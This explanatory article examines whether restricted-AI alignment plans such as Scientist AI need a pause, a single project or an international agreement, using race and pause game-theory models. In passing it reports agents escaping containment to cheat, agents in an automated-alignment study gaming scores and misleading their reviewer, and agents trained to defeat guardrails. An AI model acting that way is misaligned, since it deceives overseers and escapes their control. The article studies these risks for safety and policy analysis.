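# Whether restricted-AI alignment strategies require a pause, a monopoly or an international agreement

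## What restricted AI is, and why competitors threaten it

Restricted AI is artificial intelligence whose developers limit what it can do or aim at, to make it safer to use than a system that acts freely. A restricted system might only answer questions, or only estimate how likely an event is. Its opposite is an agent, which plans and acts over many steps in pursuit of a goal. Some researchers propose a restricted-first plan, in which restricted AI would help people solve alignment before anyone builds more capable and freer systems. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers intend.

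The plan takes time. Companies and governments that build agents may not wait for it, and a competitor's unaligned agent could do the harm that the careful developer was trying to avoid. This raises the question of whether the plan needs an institution that holds competitors back.

AI agents have already behaved dangerously. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* about agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and had coordinated toward goals nobody had specified, including cyber attacks. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, is the best-known advocate of restricted AI as an alternative to agents.

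### Oracles, tools and Scientist AI

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Nick Bostrom discussed it in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), and *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) had already defined it in nearly the same way. Bostrom distinguished it from the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and the sovereign, which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives. His definition covers only the AI's output. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, an oracle may be a simple instrument or a full rational agent that can act only by answering. Such an agent still has aims, and its answers can steer the people who read them.

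The same guide quotes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's old objection that a machine that answers hard questions has to decide what to think about and how to acquire knowledge, so it needs something like goals even if nobody asks it to act. A very narrow oracle may escape this objection. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes a machine that reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. Such a machine might well be safe, but the entry offers no way to use it to save the world.

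Tool AI is AI built for set tasks under human direction, without broad autonomy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in 2012 with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. *Superintelligence 16*, the next guide in the series, reprints the passage. An agent and a tool can both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the agent then executes the action, while the tool explains it to a person. Karnofsky held that programmers can separate calculating from executing in most modern software. Bostrom was less hopeful. One participant in the reading group understood him to mean that a strong enough search for good plans more or less amounts to having a goal, whoever carries the plans out.

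Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, begins at an earlier stage, with how the system learns. The system explains and predicts the world with stated uncertainty, and it is non-agentic, meaning that it pursues no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two components. A world model generates theories to explain observations and weights each theory by its probability. A question-answering inference machine then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and uses those theories to return the probability of Y given X. It keeps no memory between queries. Scientist AI also treats human writing as evidence to explain. A sentence in its training data shows only that somebody wrote it, and the system assigns a separate probability to whether the sentence is true.

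Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to have no hidden goals, partly because training changes only its internal parameters, against a fixed set of data, and never rewards it for what happens in the world after an answer. Another reason is that the method favours short theories, halving a theory's prior probability for every extra bit of description. Ten bits of concealed instructions would make a theory's prior probability 1,024 times lower, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten.

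LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, has since formalized the argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team under Bengio, proves that training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. A dangerous one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. The proof depends on assumptions about how training proceeds and how rare dangerous predictors are to begin with.

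A commenter on the online summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* questioned the distinction between agents and other AI, pointing out that an AI which only grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the move it grades highest. Bengio and colleagues concede that, in practice, anyone who has a Scientist AI can turn it into an agent by asking it how to reach some goal, acting on the answer, and feeding the results back in. A rival who stole or copied a restricted system would therefore have much of what it needed to build an unrestricted one.

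### The restricted-first plan, step by step

Under this plan, a developer builds the restricted system, checks its answers, uses it for alignment research, designs a successor, tests the successor and releases it. Bengio and colleagues outline the research part as one of three uses for Scientist AI. The other two are speeding up science in general and serving as a guardrail, which checks an agent's proposed actions and can block them. Each step requires a sacrifice that a company building agents directly can avoid or reduce. The total is the safety tax, meaning the time, money or performance a developer gives up by choosing the safer design.

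In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would take the cheaper route of fine-tuning an existing frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) into a guardrail, which they admit gives weaker assurances. The full design requires another training run on the largest scale, starting from scratch, because today's models have learned by imitating people and may have picked up human drives. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* put LawZero's funding at $30 million, and Bengio described the aim as demonstrating the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would then pay for training at frontier scale.

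Checking the answers takes human time, and how much depends on the question. *From Superintelligence*, a set of unsigned notes on Bostrom's book, observes that some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. Mathematical proofs are an example. Developers can also put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. A research strategy is harder to check than a proof. *Tools versus agents* points out that the most effective plan may be a long string of commands, which would leave human judges dependent on the tool's own summary of it. *Superintelligence 15* adds that a daily check on a system that does a vast amount of work between checks causes little delay, while requiring a person to understand each internal decision would slow everything down.

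Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to help with alignment research, by helping scientists find out whether and how anyone can design a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than people, with assured safety. Scientist AI would propose theories and choose the experiments likely to resolve the most uncertainty between them. People would run the experiments and return the results. An agent could write the code, run it and begin the next experiment without waiting for people, so Scientist AI may be much slower at this step. The developer accepts the delay to get research it can trust, because an untrusted agent doing the same work might propose code with back doors that no human reviewer would catch.

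Designing the successor means rejecting designs whose safety nobody can establish, even though some of them may be the quickest to build. Researchers may also find that no safe design exists, a possibility Bengio and colleagues leave open. The plan would then end without a successor, and a temporary restraint on competitors would have given researchers more time without leading to a solution.

Testing includes red-teaming, which is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail. While it lasts, a finished and valuable system earns nothing.

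Restrictions still put a developer at a disadvantage after release, at least if the successor runs under a guardrail. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch and a Scientist AI predictor that first forecasts the likely consequences. A cautious guardrail will sometimes block useful actions. Bengio also holds that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so the operator may have to pay for two very capable systems while a competitor pays for one.

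### Why competitors may not wait

Companies have a commercial incentive to build agents. In *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Bengio named the commercial value of automating human tasks as one of the forces behind agents' rapid improvement. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reported that he had acknowledged in an interview with Fortune that most leading laboratories were still pursuing autonomous agents for quick profits and lower costs. A tool keeps a person involved in every decision, but *Superintelligence 16* argues that if people are slow and scarce compared with the machines, there may be strong pressure to automate the decisions too. Each company can recognize the danger and still expect to lose customers if it alone holds back.

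States face the same problem with more at stake. An agent that could run research or cyber operations would be useful to an army as well as a business, and a government that restrains its own developers cannot be sure its rival is doing the same. Bengio and colleagues warn that when perceived competitive pressure makes developers less cautious, they are more likely to lose control of what they build.

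Suppose a company called Alder could now build a powerful agent in two months. The restricted-first plan would take it twelve months, so its safety tax, measured in time, is ten months. Alder's lead over its nearest competitor, Birch, is nine months, meaning that Birch is now where Alder was nine months ago. But Birch can read what Alder has published and hire people who worked there, so it needs only six months to reach Alder's current position. This is the catch-up time, which is how long a rival needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

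If Alder now takes the restricted route and Birch does not, Birch catches up in month six and has its agent in month eight. Alder finishes in month twelve, four months too late. Unless Alder can close the gap by doing the safe work faster, or by keeping its methods secret so that Birch catches up more slowly, somebody has to slow Birch down.

This idea dates from the start of the debate on tool AI. One participant in the reading group on Bostrom's book asked whether anything would work better than a treaty against moving from tools to agents. Another thought the world might rely on tools for only about ten years, which would make long-term stability less of a worry. That is still far longer than any lead in the example.

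### Four routes and a baseline

A multilateral pause is an agreement among states to stop or cap frontier AI development for a time. It would halt Birch, and Alder too unless its terms allowed work on restricted AI.

A single project is an arrangement in which only one body may develop the most capable AI. It can be a national or international consortium in which Alder and Birch pool their staff and computers, so they have no reason to race each other.

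A nationalised project is a single project that one government owns or directs. It ends the race only among developers that government can command. If Birch is a foreign company, it keeps competing, perhaps with its own government's help.

Conditional commitments are promises to slow or stop if a stated condition holds, such as rivals doing the same. Alder might promise not to build its agent as long as Birch doesn't build one either. Both companies stay independent, and each has to believe the other.

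The baseline is a world in which nothing restrains any AI developer. Alder can still follow the restricted-first plan, but only for as long as its lead over competitors lasts.

### What "require" can mean

The claim that the plan requires one of these routes can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement over whether restricted AI needs protection comes from confusing them.

Read strictly, the claim is that no plan that starts with restricted AI can work without a pause, a monopoly or an international agreement. A single credible way for a developer to finish such a plan in time without any of these would refute it.

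On the lead-dependent reading, the plan can work without the route only if the developer's lead is long enough. Alder needs help because its plan delays it by ten months and Birch catches up in six. If better methods cut this safety tax to five months, Alder would finish first without help. Whether the claim is true can therefore vary by company and by year, and settling it requires estimates of leads, catch-up times and safety taxes.

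On the better-odds reading, the route only makes success more likely. Alder is unsure of its own numbers. It might gain a year if Birch runs into technical trouble, or lose its whole lead overnight if a thief copies the restricted system. Holding competitors back would improve Alder's chances in most such cases, but the improvement has to outweigh the route's own dangers. If a single project made a rogue agent slightly less likely and an abuse of power by its managers much more likely, the restricted-first plan would be better off without it.

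## Arguments over whether restricted AI needs protection from competition

People who think restricted AI needs protection from competition expect that, for most careful developers, the delay caused by safety measures (the "safety tax") will be longer than the time rivals need to catch up. Those who disagree hope to shorten that delay, or think each government has a selfish reason to restrain its own less careful developers.

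### Why agents may beat tools

The fullest argument that tool AIs will lose to agents is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. Gwern claims that agents are better than tools at both getting things done and learning, and that customers, companies and armies choose whatever performs best. Anyone who keeps to tools will therefore lose to somebody who doesn't, and a world that relies on tools will not do so for long.

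The claim about getting things done rests on the time human approval takes. A person must approve each of a tool's decisions, and if that person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. The person may not add much safety either. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

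A system that chooses its own examples can learn from far fewer of them. Suppose a learner must find the point on a line where the right answer changes from no to yes. With random examples, it needs roughly 1/ε of them to get within ε of that point. If it picks each example itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is about 10 examples instead of 1,000. Gwern also cites AlphaGo, the Go program, which reached professional strength by predicting human moves but became superhuman only by playing against itself.

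Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always decline to act and merely answer, and can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, whereas Alder needs to know what it and Birch can each build this year with the money they have. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. The proof also leaves out what it takes to make the agent safe.

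Many of the "actions" on Gwern's list also take place inside the machine. A neural network acts in this sense when it chooses which parts of its input to concentrate on or how long to keep computing, and a restricted system can do both. But Scientist AI has to wait for people to run experiments in the outside world. The remaining argument is mostly about this delay, which will vary by task.

Commercial pressure is harder to dispute. Gwern allows that regulation or fear of disaster could slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the commercial pressure to persist. That pressure may not be the only thing pushing companies towards agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, so a company could drift towards agents without deciding to build them.

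### Why a safe oracle may not be enough

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that agents make better products. Its *AGI Ruin* lists reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual work. *AGI Ruin* argues that chips and knowledge spread, so two years after the leading developer can build a system capable of destroying the world, five others can too. A developer who builds only a system that is safe because it is weak does nothing to stop them. Stopping them would take an AI powerful enough to do something enormous, such as destroying every GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. MIRI offers this example only as a rough measure of the power required. On this argument, any restricted system powerful enough to stop the other developers would be too powerful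 to be safe.

The conclusion depends on how dangerous the other systems are. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* includes the premise that most goals would give a capable AI a reason to kill people if it found an easy and reliable way to do so. Readers who reject that premise have less reason to worry about what Birch builds.

The argument also has a gap when applied to the restricted-first plan. In that plan, Alder asks the oracle to help find an alignment method that Alder could then give away, not to stop Birch. If the method is cheap and arrives before Birch releases its agent, Birch has good reason to adopt it, since a rogue agent would harm Birch as well. If the method is expensive or Birch has already released its agent, MIRI's conclusion still holds.

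According to MIRI, even if every powerful developer held back, this would only postpone the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. MIRI is therefore asking for much more than a promise from the largest companies, and it has since drafted an international agreement.

Bostrom described a danger that would remain even if everybody built oracles. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, he warned that an oracle working exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. Restricting an oracle's goals does not restrict what its operator does with it, so whether one developer's oracle leaves people safe depends partly on what a rival developer, or that rival's government, has built in the meantime.

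*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* argues that restriction could instead make coordination easier. In its view, the central task is to prevent anyone from releasing an AGI that acts in the world without human control. If the permitted systems are already agents with safety rules, a single rogue employee could delete the rules. Allowing only oracles would put a higher technical barrier between permitted and forbidden systems. That barrier may be low for Scientist AI, because users could easily turn it into an agent.

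### Whether a cheaper design would remove the problem

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wants alignment methods to be competitive, meaning that an AI built with such a method should cost about as much and work about as well as one built without it. Careful developers would then give up little, and safety would not require special coordination with their rivals.

A method can help without fully meeting this standard. Even a partial cut in the safety tax could let Alder finish first. Eliminating the tax would do more, because Birch could then adopt the safe design without giving anything up, although this wouldn't force Birch to adopt it.

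Bengio believes his design can come close to Christiano's standard. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that Scientist AI changes only the training objective and the way developers present the data. It can use the same network designs and raw text as current models, along with any improvements other companies make. He does not expect it to cost significantly more to train. He also expects it to be more capable than current models of the same size, because a system that learns the causes behind its data should cope better with unfamiliar situations.

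Bengio has also moved towards Gwern's view of what people will buy. *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, his 2025 article, called for general-purpose systems that do not act like the agents the industry wants. By the 2026 interview, he was planning an agent of his own, built on the predictor. One neural network would estimate the probability that an action achieves the user's goal and, separately, the probability that it causes harm. Developers would train it so that its choice of actions could not exploit errors in its estimates of harm. Bengio thinks the mathematics behind the predictor's safety extends to this agent.

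If he is right, Alder could sell agents too, and Gwern's argument would no longer count against it. But Alder would have to wait for them. Bengio said the agentic version might take "more years than months". In the meantime, LawZero offers the guardrail.

Bengio agreed with the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, that a guardrail could roughly double the computing bill, though he had also said that it might need less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. A rival that already uses a second full-scale language model as a monitor is paying about double, so replacing that monitor with an honest one might add little to its bill.

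A more serious limitation in a race is that a guardrail screens only the agents of operators who choose to install it, and Birch may not. Bengio also said that if somebody separately trains an agent to defeat a guardrail, the situation is "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect and the agent will find a way past. His guarantees cover harm that an AI does of its own accord, but not people who use AI to do harm or who remove the guardrail.

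For these reasons, Bengio thinks institutions would still be needed even with a cheap, safe design. He expects such a design to make regulation easier, since governments would no longer have to choose between safety and economic growth, but he would still want rules for companies that ignore the design. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. He did not know whether researchers would solve alignment before AI became transformative.

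### Whether states would restrain their own companies

Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks governments can act before there is a treaty. In his October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*, he predicts that companies will be able to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. The country that won the race to AGI would then lose along with everyone else, so he calls it a suicide race. He also argues that AI tools can deliver almost everything people currently want from AI. He concludes that each state does best by allowing any tool that meets national safety standards and forbidding AGI until its makers can show that they control it.

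States already regulate medicines and aircraft this way, for their own benefit. Tegmark expects international cooperation to follow, as regulators compare their rules and exporters ask for common ones. The United States and China would then have a reason to press other countries to adopt similar standards.

Tegmark defines a tool as any AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals. This includes self-driving cars and today's military systems, so companies could keep many profitable products, and the safety tax would be smaller than under a rule that allowed only oracles. Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, also wants to prevent AGI and develop tools instead. He sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which gives regulators something more definite to prohibit.

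The argument for restraint without a treaty is strongest if a government believes its rival is holding back. Suppose the government thinks losing control of AGI would be ten times as bad as winning the race would be good. Racing then makes sense only if the chance of keeping control is above 10/11, or about 91%. Tegmark considers the real chance far lower, which would make restraint the better choice.

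If a government's rival is already racing, the rival's system could cause disaster even if the government stays out. Staying out therefore avoids less of the danger, and it gives up any chance of controlling AGI first. A government that puts its chance of control at only 10% might still race, unless it thinks a second competitor would make disaster much more likely. One reader of Tegmark's essay replied that the crux was whether losing control of AI is worse than permanent authoritarian rule. A government that fears its rival's victory almost as much as human extinction has a stronger reason to race.

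Even if Tegmark is right, restricted AI would still need national regulators to protect it. They could protect Alder from Birch if both were American, but if Birch were Chinese, Alder would depend on the Chinese government reaching the same conclusion as the US government.

### What restriction costs in practice

Nobody has yet measured how much performance Scientist AI loses at the scale of the leading models. LawZero's main results are mathematical, and in the 2026 interview Bengio said the decisive experiments were still to be done. In one, researchers would train models with fewer than ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In another, they would fine-tune a larger model and check whether it becomes more honest without becoming less capable.

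In early tests, LawZero found that most open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored worse on standard benchmarks after almost any fine-tuning. Bengio suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training might therefore reflect lost test preparation rather than lost ability, and LawZero needs a way to distinguish the two.

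Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions, far more than LawZero had raised by the time of the interview. Bengio thought companies could afford that but were too busy competing to give a different method their attention. Wiblin pointed out that a leading company that moved a fifth of its staff to the project would fall behind if it failed, while a company already behind would have less to lose. The developers furthest ahead may therefore be the least willing to risk their lead on restricted AI. Bengio expects the first buyers to come from fields such as banking and the military, where unreliable agents can do the most damage.

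Agents have begun to do alignment research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known faults to fix in small open-weight models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training).

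Five agents, all built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of the others' results, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and started again. A separate AI monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.

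For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method beat the original model on a test that no agent had seen. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, the agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

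Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips for training, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The agents produced 1,601 methods. If a restricted system had proposed the same methods and a person had spent four hours implementing and running each one, the work would have taken about 6,400 hours and cost nearly $1 million. Forty people could do it in a month, so a rich developer could avoid much of the delay from this part of the safety tax by hiring more people.

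Restricted AI might also recover some of the speed by writing the code for each experiment, which an ordinary program could then run and score. In one test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' setup one at a time. Without the survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% when they had it. Removing internet access made no detectable difference. Each result comes from a single run, but the second suggests that developers could withdraw internet access, one of the riskier freedoms, with little loss of performance. Automating the whole cycle is riskier, because a system that receives every result and decides what to try next is close to being an agent.

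In a test closer to how a company might use such agents, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an audit covering the ten faults to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. Bengio has asked companies not to use an untrusted AI in this way to design the next generation.

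Monitoring confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, though eight involved misleading the reviewer. None of the 39 produced a method that the study reported as its best, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Researchers also already knew how to measure all ten faults. Much alignment research is harder to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI reviewers notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system. This could happen even if no agent sabotaged the research. An honest Scientist AI would therefore not remove the danger, although its estimates of its own uncertainty might expose some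 of the errors.

A developer who refuses to use agents therefore gives up a fast and cheap source of alignment research on measurable faults. The study provides much less evidence about the difficult problems for which Bengio most wants a trustworthy assistant. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, since some failures may appear only when agents work for days. Agents could then save Birch more time in building a more powerful system than in building a safe one.

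### The quantities on which the dispute turns

The safety tax is the most uncertain quantity. Bengio expects the running costs to be low, but for a developer that waits for his agentic version, the tax also includes the years needed to build it. The tax will be larger still if competitors can use agents for research that restricted AI can do only with human help.

If restricting its AI slows a leading developer down, the developer stays ahead only if the delay is shorter than its lead minus the time rivals save by copying its work. Secrecy would preserve more of the lead, but it would also make the developer slower to share safety methods that it wants rivals to adopt.

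It also matters whether a restricted system can protect people from agents built by others. A guardrail cannot do this if the other operator refuses to install it. If restricted AI could find and repair weaknesses before a hostile agent exploited them, Alder could finish after Birch and still prevent a disaster. Otherwise, Alder has to finish first, persuade Birch to use a safe design, or rely on someone with the power to stop Birch.

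## Mathematical models of racing and holding back

Several researchers have built mathematical models of leads, safety taxes and catch-up times. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the models can't predict what any company or government will do. They help identify which quantities matter most and how sensitive the results are to each guess.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

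A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

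When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both choose safety s, either team can raise its chance of winning by ε/μ by lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, so its expected loss is ε/2. Neither team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(2e). With μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

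The situation of Alder, the careful developer in the earlier example, is closer to a version of the model in which everyone knows everyone's capability. The stronger team then always wins, and its safety equals its lead in capability divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the weaker team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions further. If e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety of 0.3, and complete safety requires a lead of 1. This result matches the lead-dependent reading, on which a developer can manage without outside help only if its lead is long enough.

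The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to three races with μ = 1 and gives the chance of disaster in each.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or merging rival projects. Merging also reduces the number of teams, which usually helps and is the simplest mathematical argument for a single project. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

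The race is safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, because a team that might be far ahead or far behind has less reason to take risks. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the risk. In the table, it makes no difference at e = 1 and lowers the risk at e = 0.5. With e = 1 and μ = 2, it raises the risk from 33% to 42%.

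The danger of openness matters for any agreement that lets inspectors into a rival's laboratories. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that this danger depends largely on how much luck the race involves. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues let a lower-scoring state win some of the time and call a race decisive when a small advantage makes victory much more likely.

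When capability almost entirely determines who wins a race between bitter rivals, openness is dangerous, because two states that know they are level will both drop their precautions to get ahead. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains a state less, and openness is safer than secrecy. A state that learns it is far behind may also stop competing. The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and the United States, believing it was behind, built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had 4.

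Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser tests dangerous systems too, each state benefits less from its own precautions, and both take fewer of them. This is worse for Alder, because even if it finishes first with a safe system, its competitor Birch can still cause the disaster.

Competitors in these models cannot stop, sign an agreement or inspect a rival. The models explain why competitors give up safety, but finding out how many months a pause could last requires a model that includes time.

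### How long a leader can stop alone

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, models two countries during the period in which AI speeds up its own development. This period begins when the leading country has AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes the leader 18 months. The follower starts six months behind.

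Gan takes several of his numbers from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group said it was highly uncertain about the speed of this period and the difficulty of alignment. It offered its figures, including the 18 months and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, only as an example.

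In the model, the follower progresses in two ways. It does its own research, at a speed of a. It also learns from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. When the leader halts, the follower at first moves at a + δG₀, where G₀ is the gap on the day of the halt. As the gap closes there is less left to copy, so the follower slows down. If its own research speed stays constant, its catch-up time is

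T = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a.

The quantity u is the ratio of the follower's copied progress to the progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower was getting 80% of its progress by copying the leader.

A six-month lead can therefore give the leader about 12 months. Suppose the leader and follower were each making one unit of progress a month, so the gap is six units, and the follower copied 80% of its progress from the leader. The follower's own research then contributes 0.2 units a month. After the leader stops, the follower needs just under four months to close the first three units of the gap. The last three take another eight months, because the follower has to do more and more of the work itself.

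Gan's model assumes the 12-month catch-up time, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that a rival would need about a year. Gan then calculates what share of the follower's progress would have to come from copying for that estimate to be true. Nobody has measured the real share. With the catch-up time held at 12 months, copying would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight. Gan's main version, which also lets AI speed up the follower's own research, requires 81%.

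In the earlier example, Birch was nine months behind Alder but needed only six to catch up. Under the simple formula, a rival that was only keeping pace with the leader can't catch up in less time than it was behind. A rival that does its own research and has growing computing power can. Gan calculates that a follower six months behind, with as much computing power as the leader and no copying, would catch up in 4.4 months. How long a leader can stop without losing its lead thus depends heavily on why the follower is behind. When the leader stops publishing results worth copying, this slows a rival that relies on copied ideas but not one with plenty of chips and good researchers.

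A leader can also modestly lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up. Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security, extends that time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, perhaps by restricting its access to chips, extends it from 12 months to 13.5.

If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario is 80%. A 12-month halt by the leader, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29%, provided that the danger from the follower's programme ends when the leader finishes. But a rule that slows the leader by capping the monthly risk from its own AI raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The rule delays the leader mostly near the end, so the follower catches up when both have very dangerous systems. For a developer with a restricted-first plan, this favours doing the slow work early.

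### What each side gains from a mutual pause

A mutual pause removes the 12-month limit, because the follower stops too. Both countries halt research that makes AI more capable and continue research that makes it safer. Each then must choose whether to keep its promise or attempt a breakout, meaning a secret advance.

Gan assigns a payoff to each outcome. He assumes that a country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and that it expects half of that control if both countries pause or both advance. He sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

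| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the other never responds | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by advancing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both paused. Advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Without monitoring, both advance and each gets 1.0.

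Monitoring changes the first comparison. If inspectors find a breakout in time and the other country resumes its own programme, the cheat gets 1.0, the payoff of an open race. The threat to resume is believable because the cheated country would also get 1.0 by resuming, compared with 0.6 by waiting.

A country will keep its promise if the chance of getting caught is above about 32%. Cheating gains it 0.7 if it goes undetected (3.2 − 2.5) and loses it 1.5 if it is caught (2.5 − 1.0), so the expected gain and loss are equal when the chance of detection is 0.7/2.2.

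Inspectors need that 32% chance of finding a secret programme within the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and its success. Let m be the average number of findings they would make per month if a secret programme existed, and w the window in months. The chance that they find it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is now the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. For this to reach 32%, m × w must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring.

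Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 payoff units for each unit of m, which is measured in findings a month. A country gains 1.5 payoff units by cooperating instead of racing (2.5 − 1.0), so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. This limits m to 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month.

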